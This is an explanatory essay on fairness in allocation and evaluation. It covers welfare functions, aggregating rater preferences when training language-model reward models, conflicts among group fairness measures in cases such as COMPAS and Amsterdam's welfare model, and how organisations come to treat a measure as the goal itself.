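The city picks C if it wants the largest total. If it instead maximises the Nash product, which is the four figures multiplied together, it picks B by a narrow margin. Under maximin, which compares options only by how the worst-off person does, it picks A.

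Maximising the total is utilitarian because it counts an hour the same whoever gets it. In a move from B to C, the worst-off resident loses two hours but the others gain nine between them, so a utilitarian who measures welfare in hours accepts the change.

People often call maximin Rawlsian, after the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that social inequalities should work to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged. Rawls was writing about society's basic institutions and goods such as income and opportunity, not about individual decisions such as bus timetables. Maximin can be extreme as a general objective. For example, it would rule out a timetable that cut one resident's saving from 4 hours to 3.9 and gave the other three 50 hours each.

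The Nash product fits prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Doubling anyone's figure doubles the product, so going from 1 hour to 2 counts as much as going from 8 to 16. But the result depends on the baseline. If the city uses a baseline slower than walking that adds an hour to every figure, the products become 625 for A, 1,512 for B and 1,960 for C, so C now wins even though no journey has changed.

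A family of formulas called α-fairness covers all three rules. For each person with outcome *u*, it adds the following term to the score:

*u*^(1 − α) / (1 − α)

When α is 1, the term is ln *u* instead. Setting α to 0 gives the total, setting it to 1 gives the same ranking as the Nash product, and the ranking approaches maximin as α grows without limit. If one resident has half as many hours as another, a small gain for her counts twice as much when α is 1, four times as much when α is 2, and 32 times as much when α is 5. In this example, C ranks first until α is just below 1, B ranks first from there to about 5.2, and A ranks first above that. Bus data can't show which value of α is right. The city could ask residents how they would make such trade-offs, but they would probably give different answers.

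Inequality indices measure how unequal a distribution is, regardless of how much people have overall. The Gini index is the average gap between two randomly drawn people (who may be the same person), divided by twice the average outcome. It is 0 for A, 0.18 for B and 0.34 for C. The Atkinson index is the share of the total that could be given up without lowering the welfare score if the rest were split equally, so computing it requires choosing a welfare function first. With α at 1, C's 29 hours give the same welfare score as 20.6 hours shared equally, so its index is 0.29, compared with 0.06 for B.

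Neither index works as an objective by itself, because a timetable that saves everyone only one minute gets a perfect score of 0. A common remedy is to multiply the average outcome by one minus the index. With the Gini index, C then scores highest, at 4.8 to B's 4.5 and A's 4. With the Atkinson index, B scores highest, at 5.18 to C's 5.15. Even if the city decides to penalise inequality, the choice between B and C depends on which index it uses.

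All these formulas give the same score if two residents swap places. This makes them impartial, but they also ignore whether the person who saves one hour is a cleaner with no other way to work or a retired man who likes walking. The city can adjust the figures for need, but then someone has to decide how much an hour is worth to each person.

### A coin toss between equal claimants

Suppose a hospital has one dose of medicine and two patients, Maya and Tom, with equal need and an equal claim to it. Tossing a coin seems fairer than giving the dose to Maya. In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used this kind of case to argue against judging policies by their expected welfare.

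A patient who gets the dose counts as 1, and one who doesn't counts as 0. An impartial welfare function gives (1, 0) and (0, 1) the same score, *w*. The expected score of a coin toss is half of *w* plus half of *w*, which is *w*. The toss is therefore no better than choosing Maya, whether the hospital uses the total, the Nash product or maximin. Anyone who prefers the toss violates independence, one of the von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions.

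The hospital could instead apply the welfare function to each patient's chances. Choosing Maya gives her and Tom chances of (1, 0), while a toss gives them (½, ½), so the toss is now better under maximin. But suppose Maya wins the toss and hasn't yet received the dose. Her chance is now 1 and Tom's is 0, and another toss would make them equal again. Unless the rule accounts for the first toss, a hospital following it would keep tossing forever.

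The philosopher John Broome replied that fair treatment is part of the outcome. If the hospital simply chooses Maya, Tom goes without the dose and is also treated unfairly, whereas if he loses a toss, he only goes without the dose. These are different outcomes with different scores, so the toss can have higher expected welfare without violating independence.

This reply saves the theory but makes scoring harder, because the hospital must record how it decided who received the dose as well as who received it, and must put a value on the unfairness. The theory also risks becoming empty, since people who can describe outcomes in as much detail as they like can defend almost any set of preferences as consistent. Broome's solution is to treat outcomes as different only when the difference justifies a preference between them, but that requires a judgement about fairness before anyone calculates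 a score.

### How a distribution came about

Robert Nozick made a broader objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He asked readers to start with whatever distribution of money they consider fair, then imagine that a million basketball fans each choose to pay 25 cents to watch Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. The new distribution may score badly on the reader's preferred formula, although it came about only through choices people were entitled to make. Nozick concluded that a government committed to such a formula would have to keep interfering with such choices, and that justice depends on how people got what they have.

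A welfare function that depends only on final holdings gives the same score whether Chamberlain's fans paid him the $250,000 or he stole it from them. That part of Nozick's objection is hard to deny, but critics doubt the rest because a fair starting point might include taxes on later earnings. The objection is also weaker when a public body allocates something that nobody yet owns, such as a new bus service. History can matter there too, for example if the council promised one district a night bus in return for accepting a waste plant. A formula could include broken promises, but someone would have to record them and decide how much each one matters.

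### Taking turns

Some goods can't be shared at any one moment. Suppose two nurses have one parking space between them. Every day, one gets it and the other doesn't, so an impartial formula gives each day the same score whether they alternate or the same nurse always gets it. To assign the space fairly, a scheduling program has to keep track of who had it yesterday, and a reward that depends only on the latest step can't train it to do so. Subramani and colleagues note that many methods for learning a reward from people also assume that the latest step is enough.

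Whether a distribution looks fair can also depend on when someone checks. Alamdari and colleagues compare two ways to send 80,000 vaccine doses to two countries over four months. One plan sends 20,000 a month, to country A for the first two months and to country B for the last two. The other sends 10,000 a month to each. Both countries finish with 40,000 under either plan. But if an official records the lower of the two running totals each month, the first plan scores 0, 0, 20,000 and 40,000, and the second scores 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000. COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to have participating countries progress at the same rate, and its algorithm took past allocations into account.

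Reducing each month to one score also removes information about which country lost out. If January's allocation was unfair to A and February's was equally unfair to B, the two may balance out, but the monthly scores would be just as low if A had lost out both times. The program therefore has to keep each country's figures separate until it combines the months.

For strict alternation, a program needs to remember only who had the space last. If the nurses work irregular shifts, it may need to count how often each has had the space, and those counts can grow without limit. Alamdari and colleagues prove that fixed memory is enough only if people's standing has finitely many possible values and a finite-memory machine can always work out the current one. An unlimited count fails this test, though a program that runs for one year needs room for only a year's counts.

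*Past-Discounting is Key for Learning Markovian Fairness with Long Horizons* (2025) proposes giving older outcomes less weight to keep the problem manageable. If each week counts for 90% as much as the week after it, a nurse's total can never exceed 10, however long she works. But a turn she missed a year ago counts for only 0.4% as much as one she missed this week. That may be reasonable for parking, but much less so for a patient who has already waited a year for surgery.

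Alamdari and colleagues also simulated a shop that bakes one doughnut at a time for five customers who come and go. They rewarded a learning system according to the Nash product, which here meant adding one to each customer's doughnut total so far and multiplying the results. Adding one keeps a customer with no doughnuts from making the product zero. Their method remembers the totals and also trains on calculations of what would have happened if the totals had been different. It shared the doughnuts better than systems with several other kinds of memory, including a neural network that had to learn what to remember. The experiment shows that a program can learn to take turns once people have chosen the formula and what the program should count.

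### When raters disagree

Training a language model on human ratings also affects who benefits from it, because users want different things. Developers usually fit the reward model to raters' choices between two responses. If 80% of raters prefer one response to another, the reward model should score the preferred one about 1.39 points higher. It gives each response one score even when raters disagree, so it acts as a voting rule whether or not its developers meant to choose one.

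*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. Most of its users come from richer families and would rather not read about Pell Grants, which are American aid for students on low incomes. Suppose eight richer students and two poorer ones use the chatbot, and two possible answers give them the following invented benefits.

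| Answer | Each richer student | Each poorer student | Total benefit | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mentions the grant | 4 | 10 | 52 | 2 |
| Leaves it out | 5 | 1 | 42 | 8 |

Mentioning the grant scores higher than leaving it out on the total, the Nash product and maximin. The reward model gives a higher score to leaving it out, because the votes don't record how much each student gains or loses.

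Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, given unlimited data and complete freedom to score each response, the reward model ranks responses by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons a response wins against the others. With more than two responses, this means the model doesn't simply follow the majority. The ranking is the same as in an election where candidates earn points for their place on each ballot. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) traces the underlying mathematics to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on scoring tournaments, and explains that the rule tends to favour answers that most people find acceptable over answers that some love and others hate.

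Borda count is also sensitive to near-duplicates. Suppose 55% of raters prefer answer P to answer Q, so P comes first. A developer then adds a paraphrase of Q that every rater finds slightly clumsier than the original. P still wins 55% of its comparisons, but Q now wins 45% of its comparisons with P and all of its comparisons with the paraphrase, an average of 72.5%. Q moves into first place even though no one has changed their mind about P and Q. Language models produce many versions of the same answer, so this could easily happen in practice. Halpern and colleagues describe a way to give less weight to large groups of similar answers, but someone has to decide how to measure similarity.

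Real reward models can't score each response independently, because they use the same parameters for all of them. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) discusses proofs that a simple reward model with the best possible fit can score response B above response A even when every rater prefers A. Shared parameters can cause this because fitting the other comparisons well can outweigh getting that pair right.

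Asking raters how strong their preferences are wouldn't necessarily solve the problem. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous. Raters can also manipulate Borda count by misreporting their preferences, for example by voting against their favourite's strongest rival every time. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that remove the incentive to misreport, and its main example is a rule that follows one rater chosen at random.

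### Protecting a minority of raters

In *MaxMin-RLHF*, Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) measured how well a single reward model predicts a minority group's choices as that group's share of the raters shrinks. They used GPT-4 to simulate two groups with different tastes.

| Majority to minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority |
|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% |
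| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% |

Most of the drop in accuracy had already occurred at 2:1, when the minority still made up a third of the raters. For smaller minorities, the reward model scored below the 50% expected from random guessing.

Chakraborty and colleagues propose training a separate reward model for each group of raters. Their method assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts their choices, retrains the reward models and repeats. It then applies maximin, training the language model at each step for whichever group is doing worst. In a test with two groups, the resulting model's answers beat the original model's 57.5% of the time by one group's standards and 60% by the other's. A language model trained with a single reward model, based on data drawn equally from both groups, achieved 56% and 52%. The comparison used only 50 prompts, with GPT-4 as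 the judge. Real raters may also not divide into two clear groups.

Maximin also requires information that comparisons don't provide. Raters' choices reveal only the differences between scores, so a developer could add 10 points to every score in one group's reward model without contradicting the data. That might change which group seems worst off, but it wouldn't change which language model has the highest weighted sum of the groups' scores. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that a weighted sum, with or without an added constant, is the only way of combining the groups' scores that gives the same best model for every set of scores consistent with the data. A developer who wants to use maximin therefore has to decide what counts as zero for each group.

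The number of comparisons each rater makes also matters. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. The averages are equal, but the Nash product favours the first response. If each rater compares the pair once, the votes split evenly, just as they would if everyone were indifferent. Developers who collect only one comparison per rater therefore rule out some welfare functions before discussing which they want. Under certain assumptions, two comparisons from each rater are enough to work out what types of rater there are and how common each is.

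Another option is to train a reward model that represents disagreement by giving each response a range of possible scores. Siththaranjan and colleagues did this with data that came half from raters judging helpfulness and half from raters judging harmlessness. On prompts designed to provoke harmful answers, an ordinary reward model scored a harmful answer above a safe one 25% of the time. Ranking responses by the low end of their range cut this to 13%, but accuracy in judging helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%.

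### How much average benefit is lost

Even a developer who cares only about the average user can't reliably maximise that average from comparisons. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, define a training method's distortion as the best achievable average benefit divided by the average that the method achieves, in the worst case. Benefits range from 0 to 1, and a number β describes how reliably raters choose the response they value more. When each rater makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below:

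(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

At β = 5, a rater chooses a response worth 1 over one worth 0 about 99% of the time, and the formula gives 2.5. To see how so much can be lost, suppose 20% of users get a benefit of 1 from response P and nothing from Q, while the other 80% get 0.1 from Q and nothing from P. The minority nearly always votes for P, but the majority has only a slight preference and votes for Q 62% of the time. The overall vote is almost exactly even, although P's average benefit is 0.2 and Q's is 0.08. If there were many responses like Q, the votes would not identify P as the best one.

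Gölz and colleagues show that training with a single reward model does worse than this limit in the worst case. Its distortion can grow exponentially with β when developers also keep the language model close to its original behaviour. The proof uses comparisons in which responses appear in very different proportions from those the original model produces, and the researchers don't know whether the distortion is as bad when the proportions match. All these results concern worst cases, so they don't show how much benefit real systems lose.

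Nash learning from human feedback searches, without a reward model, for a language model whose responses win at least half the time, on average, against those of any competing model. If raters prefer P to Q, Q to R and R to P, each by two to one, the resulting model gives each answer a third of the time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that Nash learning and max-min training make the rule for combining preferences more explicit, but that some of this work is still in preprint.

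A good guarantee for the average user can still leave some users with very little. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (2026) therefore examines whether one model can meet the same limit for several overlapping groups at once, without much more data or computation. Developers would have to list the groups in advance, and people who do badly for a reason the listed groups don't capture would have no such guarantee.

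## Fairness between groups: when accepted measures conflict

A welfare function needs a measure of each person's welfare, which courts and benefits offices rarely have. They know what they decided about each person and, sometimes, whether the decision was right. From those records they can compare how often they wrongly accused men and women, or citizens and foreigners. A large difference between groups suggests that the errors are not just chance. In some areas, such as hiring, the law may also require equal treatment of groups. People therefore often judge fairness by a few rates for each group instead of the whole distribution of outcomes.

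### Three kinds of parity

Suppose a tax office receives 1,000 returns from self-employed people and 1,000 from employees. Serious errors appear in 500 of the first group's returns and 200 of the second's. These shares, 50% and 20%, are the groups' base rates. A program flags returns for audit, with these results:

| Measure | What it counts | Self-employed | Employees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | Share of all returns that the program flags | 50% | 20% |
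| False-positive rate (FPR) | Share of correct returns that it flags | 30% | 7.5% |
| False-negative rate (FNR) | Share of faulty returns that it misses | 30% | 30% |
| Positive predictive value (PPV) | Share of flagged returns that are faulty | 70% | 70% |

One standard of fairness requires equal selection rates across groups, another requires equal false positive and false negative rates, and a third requires equal predictive value. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers equal selection rates suitable for hiring or college admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

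The tax program meets only the third standard. A flag is equally reliable for both groups, so an auditor has no reason to take it more seriously for one than for the other. But a self-employed person who filled in the form correctly is four times as likely to face an audit as an employee who did the same.

### Why the measures conflict

The difference in false-positive rates follows from the other figures. Let *p* be a group's base rate. The program correctly flags a share *p* × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each correct flag, there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones on average. Multiplying the two gives the share of the group that the program wrongly flags, and dividing by 1 − *p*, the share with correct returns, gives the false-positive rate:

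FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

With a PPV of 0.7 and an FNR of 0.3, the last two factors multiply to 0.3 in both groups. The first factor is 1 for the self-employed and 0.25 for employees, so the false-positive rates must be 30% and 7.5%, respectively. Chouldechova used this identity to show that equal predictive value rules out equal error rates when base rates differ.

The office could equalise the error rates by flagging more employee returns, but it would have to flag 240 of the 800 correct ones as well as 140 faulty ones, and only 37% of those flags would be right. It could instead flag 200 returns from each group and be right about 140 in each. That would equalise selection rates and predictive value, but the office would miss 72% of the faulty self-employed returns and only 30% of the faulty employee ones. *On Values in Fairness Optimization with Machine Learning*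 (Champion, 2025) describes a three-way conflict between broader versions of these standards.

Many programs produce a probability instead of a yes-or-no flag. For these, *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a parallel result with three conditions. The first, calibration, requires that 30% of the people with a score of 0.3 in each group turn out to be true cases, and likewise for every other score. The second requires true cases to have the same average score in both groups, and the third requires the same for everyone else.

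The tax example shows why these conditions conflict. Calibration makes each group's average score equal to its base rate. If faulty returns average *y* and correct ones average *x* in both groups, then:

- Self-employed: 0.5*y* + 0.5*x* = 0.5
- Employees: 0.2*y* + 0.8*x* = 0.2

The only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means that the program predicts perfectly which returns are faulty. Perfect prediction is one of two exceptions to the theorem. The other is equal base rates, where a program can meet all three conditions by giving everyone the same score, though that score is of little use. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a program can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the situation is close to one of these exceptions. The result applies to any way of assigning scores, including human judgement.

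### The COMPAS dispute

Both papers responded to an argument about COMPAS, software that scores criminal defendants from 1 to 10 on their risk of reoffending. Broward County in Florida used it mainly to help decide whom to release before trial. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica compared the county's scores with defendants' records over the following two years, counting any score above 4 as higher risk. The table uses figures from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

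| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| False-positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False-negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS software was biased, because black defendants who didn't reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a higher-risk score. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, later renamed equivant, "unequivocally rejects" that conclusion in its *Response to ProPublica*. It argued that a higher-risk score was about equally reliable for both groups.

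The two sides applied different standards to the same data, and the identity shows that COMPAS couldn't have met both. If the software had achieved the same PPV and FNR for white defendants as for black defendants, the false-positive rates would still have been 27% for white defendants and 45% for black defendants. If it had instead matched both of black defendants' error rates, a higher-risk score would have been right for only 51% of the white defendants who received one. Chouldechova found unequal error rates across the whole range of possible cut-offs, so moving the cut-off doesn't help.

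*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in selecting cases had raised the overall reoffending rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting it changes the predictive values but has little effect on the error rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds. More seriously, both sides relied on records of arrests and charges. If the police are more likely to arrest a black offender than a white one, some of the difference in base rates is due to policing.

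How much unequal error rates matter depends on what happens to people with high scores. Suppose a higher-risk score adds 12 months to a sentence. By Chouldechova's formula, black defendants who wouldn't reoffend would serve about 2.6 months longer on average than white defendants who wouldn't. But some courts use risk scores to decide who gets help to stay out of trouble. In those courts, a false positive may benefit the defendant, as a high score benefited patients in the hospital programme.

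### Amsterdam's welfare model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications that deserved investigation, and tried to settle the question of fairness before relying on it. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people's homes, yet more than half of their investigations found nothing wrong. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of the cases. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reproduces a joint investigation of the project by Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw.

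The model learned from 3,400 past investigations and used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not sex, age or nationality. The city consulted academics, the firm Deloitte and a council that included benefit recipients. The council opposed the experiment as disproportionate, since only around 3% of applications were fraudulent.

As its measure of fairness, the city chose the number of people wrongly flagged as a share of everyone in the group. It wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly, and it thought that comparing the share of wrong flags focused too much on efficiency. Lighthouse Reports calculated four measures for the original model:

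| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of whole group wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False-positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The first three rows suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants, while the last suggests bias against Dutch ones. The city's measure, in the second row, is easy to confuse with the false-positive rate, which counts only people with nothing to investigate. The figures imply that these people made up 53% of the Dutch group and 40% of the non-Dutch group. If the model wrongly flagged 15% of each group, the city's measure would show parity. But a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have a 37% chance of being flagged, compared with 28% for a Dutch applicant in the same position.

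To correct the model, the city gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had deserved investigation and non-Western applicants who hadn't, and less weight to the rest. On the city's measure, the gap between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The city reported in *Researchworthiness*, its public description of the model in the Algorithm Register, that Smart Check treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

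However, the groups now differed more in the share of flags that were wrong. Full-time parents were already more likely than other applicants to be wrongly suspected, and that gap grew. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that the model might also still discriminate against migrant women. Suppose a model wrongly flags 20 of 100 Dutch men, 20 of 100 non-Dutch women, and none of 100 Dutch women or 100 non-Dutch men. It wrongly flags men and women at the same rate, and Dutch and non-Dutch people at the same rate, but all the mistakes fall on two of the four subgroups. Champion cites the term "fairness gerrymandering" for this kind of problem.

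In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the corrected model. It flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also reversed, with Dutch applicants now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged, and women 22% more likely than men.

Lighthouse Reports suggests that one reason for the extra flags was that more than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold could have prevented the extra flags, but the reversal is harder to explain. The number of applications was also small for comparing many groups. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual records, so the reporters had to rely on totals that the city calculated.

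The city had closed a gap in old data, but a gap in the other direction opened when the model was used on new applicants. The impossibility results don't explain this reversal, because they don't rule out equalising a single measure on new applications. A model can therefore fail a fairness measure in practice even when that measure is the only one it has to meet.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The project's manager had wanted about another year to improve the model, but he conceded that the city couldn't say for certain it wasn't discriminating. By then the city had spent roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. It went back to using caseworkers. Its own analysis had found their decisions biased against women and Dutch nationals,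 the groups that had also done worse in the pilot.

### Levelling down

Parity measures reflect only the gap between groups, so an organisation can also improve its score by treating the better-off group worse. The tax office could add random audits of employees until their false-positive rate rose from 7.5% to 30%. Another 180 blameless employees would be audited, and no self-employed person would be better off. Philosophers call this levelling down, and *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) traces the objection against it to Derek Parfit.

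*The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (2023) argues that many fairness measures cause levelling down in practice, although the field's stated aim is to improve life for disadvantaged groups. It leaves open whether levelling down is ever justified, but finds that researchers don't collect the evidence they would need to justify it.

For example, Meta, the owner of Facebook, introduced a system to make the audience for certain ads more balanced as part of a legal settlement. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025) found that the system reduced imbalance on the settlement's measures. But it also raised advertisers' costs, so fewer people saw ads for opportunities. The settlement did not require Meta to keep the total number of views from falling.

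One remedy is to add a minimum for each group. Another, a group version of maximin, is to aim to improve the worse-off group's position instead of shrinking the gap. In the model in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026), giving more weight to equality can lower the advantaged group's acceptance rate, while giving more weight to the worse-off group's position never lowers any group's rate.

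Making a policy fairer without reducing any group's benefit may require more money. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026) designed an environmental policy that reduced the disparity between richer and poorer areas, but the richer areas benefited less than they would have under a policy that maximised total welfare. Restoring their benefit while still pursuing fairness required increasing the budget by at least half, and even then the disparity was larger than under the original fair policy.

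### Whether the conflict is unavoidable

On one reading, the impossibility results show that someone has to make a value judgment. The tax office can make its flags equally reliable or protect blameless people equally, but no formula can determine which matters more. If it combines the two gaps into a weighted score, it still has to choose the weights. Some philosophers reply that only one measure is relevant to fairness, but they disagree about which. Champion lists defenders of equal error rates, defenders of calibration, and others who would choose case by case, relax the standards, or drop them and compare harms and benefits directly.

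In *Disciplining Deliberation*, Fazelpour (2024) objects to inferring a conflict between values directly from a conflict between formulas. He discusses the supposed trade-offs between accuracy and fairness and between accuracy and interpretability. A model that satisfies a fairness constraint can't be more accurate than the most accurate model without one, but there are often many almost equally accurate models, and some may be much fairer. He gives three further reasons for caution.

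The formulas may measure the wrong things, as in the health-care case, where predicting illness instead of spending improved both fairness and the accuracy that mattered. Models are also usually part of a larger process, so a less accurate model may lead to better decisions if people understand it well enough to correct its mistakes. Finally, effects change over time. Lending to more people from a disadvantaged group may look fairer today, but if many can't repay, their credit records will suffer and the gap between groups may grow.

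These arguments are weaker against the conflict between fairness measures. Chouldechova's identity holds for any data, so replacing arrests with a perfect record of crimes would change the base rates but would remove the conflict only if the base rates became equal. A better model can make the conflict much smaller, however. If the tax program had a PPV of 95% and an FNR of 5%, the false-positive rates would be 5% and 1.25%, a gap of 3.75 percentage points instead of 22.5.

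The office could also change the base rates. If the self-employed make more errors because their form is confusing, a clearer form would bring the groups' error rates closer together and reduce the number of audits. The office could also make a wrongful flag less harmful, for example by sending a letter that asks for a missing receipt before it opens an audit. None of these options appears in a comparison of models that takes the form, the data and the penalty as fixed.

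Both readings are partly right. An office that has fixed everything else must choose between measures, and Fazelpour accepts that looking at the wider system often reveals new conflicts between values. But the office can reconsider those other decisions first. De Zwart asked why Amsterdam didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare and hadn't applied. That model's error rates might still differ between groups, but a false positive could mean an unnecessary offer of help instead of an investigation.

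## How people come to treat the measure as the quality

Amsterdam's officials had to choose a fairness measure for their welfare model, so they had reason to think about what the figure represented. Once an organisation has used a figure for a few years, people may stop thinking about what it represents. A new manager may have heard her colleagues discuss customer satisfaction only as last month's survey score.

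The manager's mistake differs from Goodhart's law, which concerns measures that get worse because someone or something optimises them. She may do nothing to raise the score, and the survey may still be accurate, but she can make bad decisions if she forgets what it leaves out. Her mistake also differs from cheating. Government Executive's *When Performance Goals Backfire* (2019) describes how staff at US veterans' hospitals misreported how quickly they were seeing patients to come closer to federal expectations. Someone who falsifies a waiting time knows that it differs from the real one, whereas the manager sincerely believes that the score is satisfaction.

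### Surrogation

Accounting researchers call this mistake surrogation. In *Lost in Translation*, Choi, Hecht and Tayler (2012) use the term to describe managers acting as though a measure were the strategic goal it represents. Suppose a shop wants satisfied customers and surveys people as they leave. It can afford either better lighting or faster repairs, but the survey doesn't cover repairs. A manager who surrogates picks the lighting because it will raise the score, and believes she has done the best she can for customers.

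Choi and colleagues based their predictions on attribute substitution, the idea from psychology that people who face a hard question often answer an easier one without noticing. For example, managers who are asked how satisfied their customers are may instead answer what the survey score was. The researchers expected managers to do this most when their pay depends on a single measure.

Two experiments compared pay based on one measure of a strategic goal with pay based on several. As predicted, people were less prone to treat the measures as the goal when their pay depended on several. Harris and Tayler, in an article that the NZ Herald reprinted, explain that using several measures makes it obvious that none of them fully captures the goal, but concede that it also makes performance harder to evaluate. If a company combines the measures into one bonus score, managers may start to treat that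 score as the goal.

Involving managers in strategy can also help. In *Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems* (2013), Choi, Hecht and Tayler found that managers surrogated less when they had helped select the strategy. The result doesn't show that letting staff pick their own metrics would solve the problem, because selecting a strategy is different from choosing the measures. The University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Don't Let Metrics Undermine Your Business* quotes advice based on this research that managers need to help develop a strategy, not just hear about it at briefings.

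Akinyele (2019), in *The Effects of Incentive Systems and Organizational Culture on Strategy Surrogation*, tested whether an organisation's culture affects surrogation. Eighty online workers, standing in for managers, read a short business case and made decisions. Akinyele randomly assigned them to fixed or performance-related pay, and to an organisation that valued either control or flexibility. Those on performance-related pay surrogated more, but culture made no detectable difference. With only about 20 people in each of the four groups, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect of culture.

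Removing bonuses probably wouldn't eliminate surrogation. A seminar paper called *Surrogation* reports that the mere presence of a measure is enough to cause it, even when nobody's pay depends on the result. It also offers evidence that surrogating takes less mental effort than keeping the measure and the goal apart. A brain-imaging experiment, *An fMRI Investigation of the Neurocognitive Processing of Measures and Strategic Objectives*, found that brain activity for phrases describing measures was more like that for concrete words, while activity for phrases describing strategic goals was more like that for abstract words. This fits the idea that measures are easier to think about, but it doesn't show that people mistake them for the goals.

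### Value capture

A manager who surrogates has lost sight of her employer's goal. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen is interested in people who lose sight of their own. Nguyen (2024), in *Value Capture*, describes a process with three steps:

1. A person or group has values that are rich, subtle or still developing.
2. They enter a setting that presents a simplified version of those values, often as a number.
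3. They adopt the simplified version unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions in that part of life.

Nguyen's main example comes from the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder, who studied the law school rankings in *US News & World Report*. Before the rankings, applicants compared schools with different missions, such as academic research, corporate law or service to a local community. This led many of them to think about what kind of lawyer they wanted to be. After the rankings appeared, most applicants tried to get into the highest-ranked school they could. Many schools gave up their distinctive missions because they lost donations and student interest when they fell in the rankings.

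Nguyen accepts that the schools may have responded to incentives without changing their values. He thinks the students were captured, since most seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake. That is hard to establish from their choices, because an ambitious student might choose the same school only because employers look at rankings. The United Nations' Human Development Index, which ranks countries by quality of life, is a clearer case. Nguyen cites the anthropologist Sally Engle Merry, who found that governments became intensely interested in their positions even though no concrete rewards depended on them. They largely ignored the long report in which the index's creators called it a gross oversimplification.

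People can use a proxy without value capture. Someone who wants to feel healthier might aim for a daily number of steps, then ask after a few months whether she feels any better. If she doesn't, she changes the target or drops it. But people can also be captured without noticing any change in their values. An academic may say throughout her career that she cares about truth, while judging each of her papers by its citations. Nguyen calls this application capture. A software team could do the same with maintainability if it counted a rewrite as successful only when the Maintainability Index rose, and a survey of the team's values wouldn't reveal the problem.

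Value capture can be voluntary and useful, as when a step counter gets someone to move more. Nguyen objects that a ready-made goal is unlikely to fit the person who adopts it. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to advance through the standard difficulty grades and was miserable. He began to enjoy it when he tried to climb as elegantly as he could instead. He could change his goal because he was paying attention to his own experience, but nobody can adjust a national ranking to suit one applicant. In a more recent interview, quoted in Daily Nous' *Value Capture in Philosophy* (2026), he says that technologies as well as institutions can supply these simplified values.

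### The case for public numbers

Institutions have good reason to use numbers, which are easy to pass between them because they leave out so much detail. Drawing on Theodore Porter's 1995 history of quantification, *Trust in Numbers*, Nguyen explains that a detailed judgement is hard to understand outside the context in which someone made it. A teacher's comments on an essay may mean little to an admissions officer at another university. A grade leaves out most of what the teacher knows, but the officer can understand it at once, average it with other grades and use it to sort thousands of applicants.

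One of Porter's examples is the hide, an old English measure of land. A hide was enough land to support an average family, so it was smaller in a fertile valley than on poor soil, whereas an acre is the same size everywhere. A king who gave each soldier a hide would treat them more equally than one who gave each soldier ten acres, but only people who knew the local soil and weather could say how big a hide should be.

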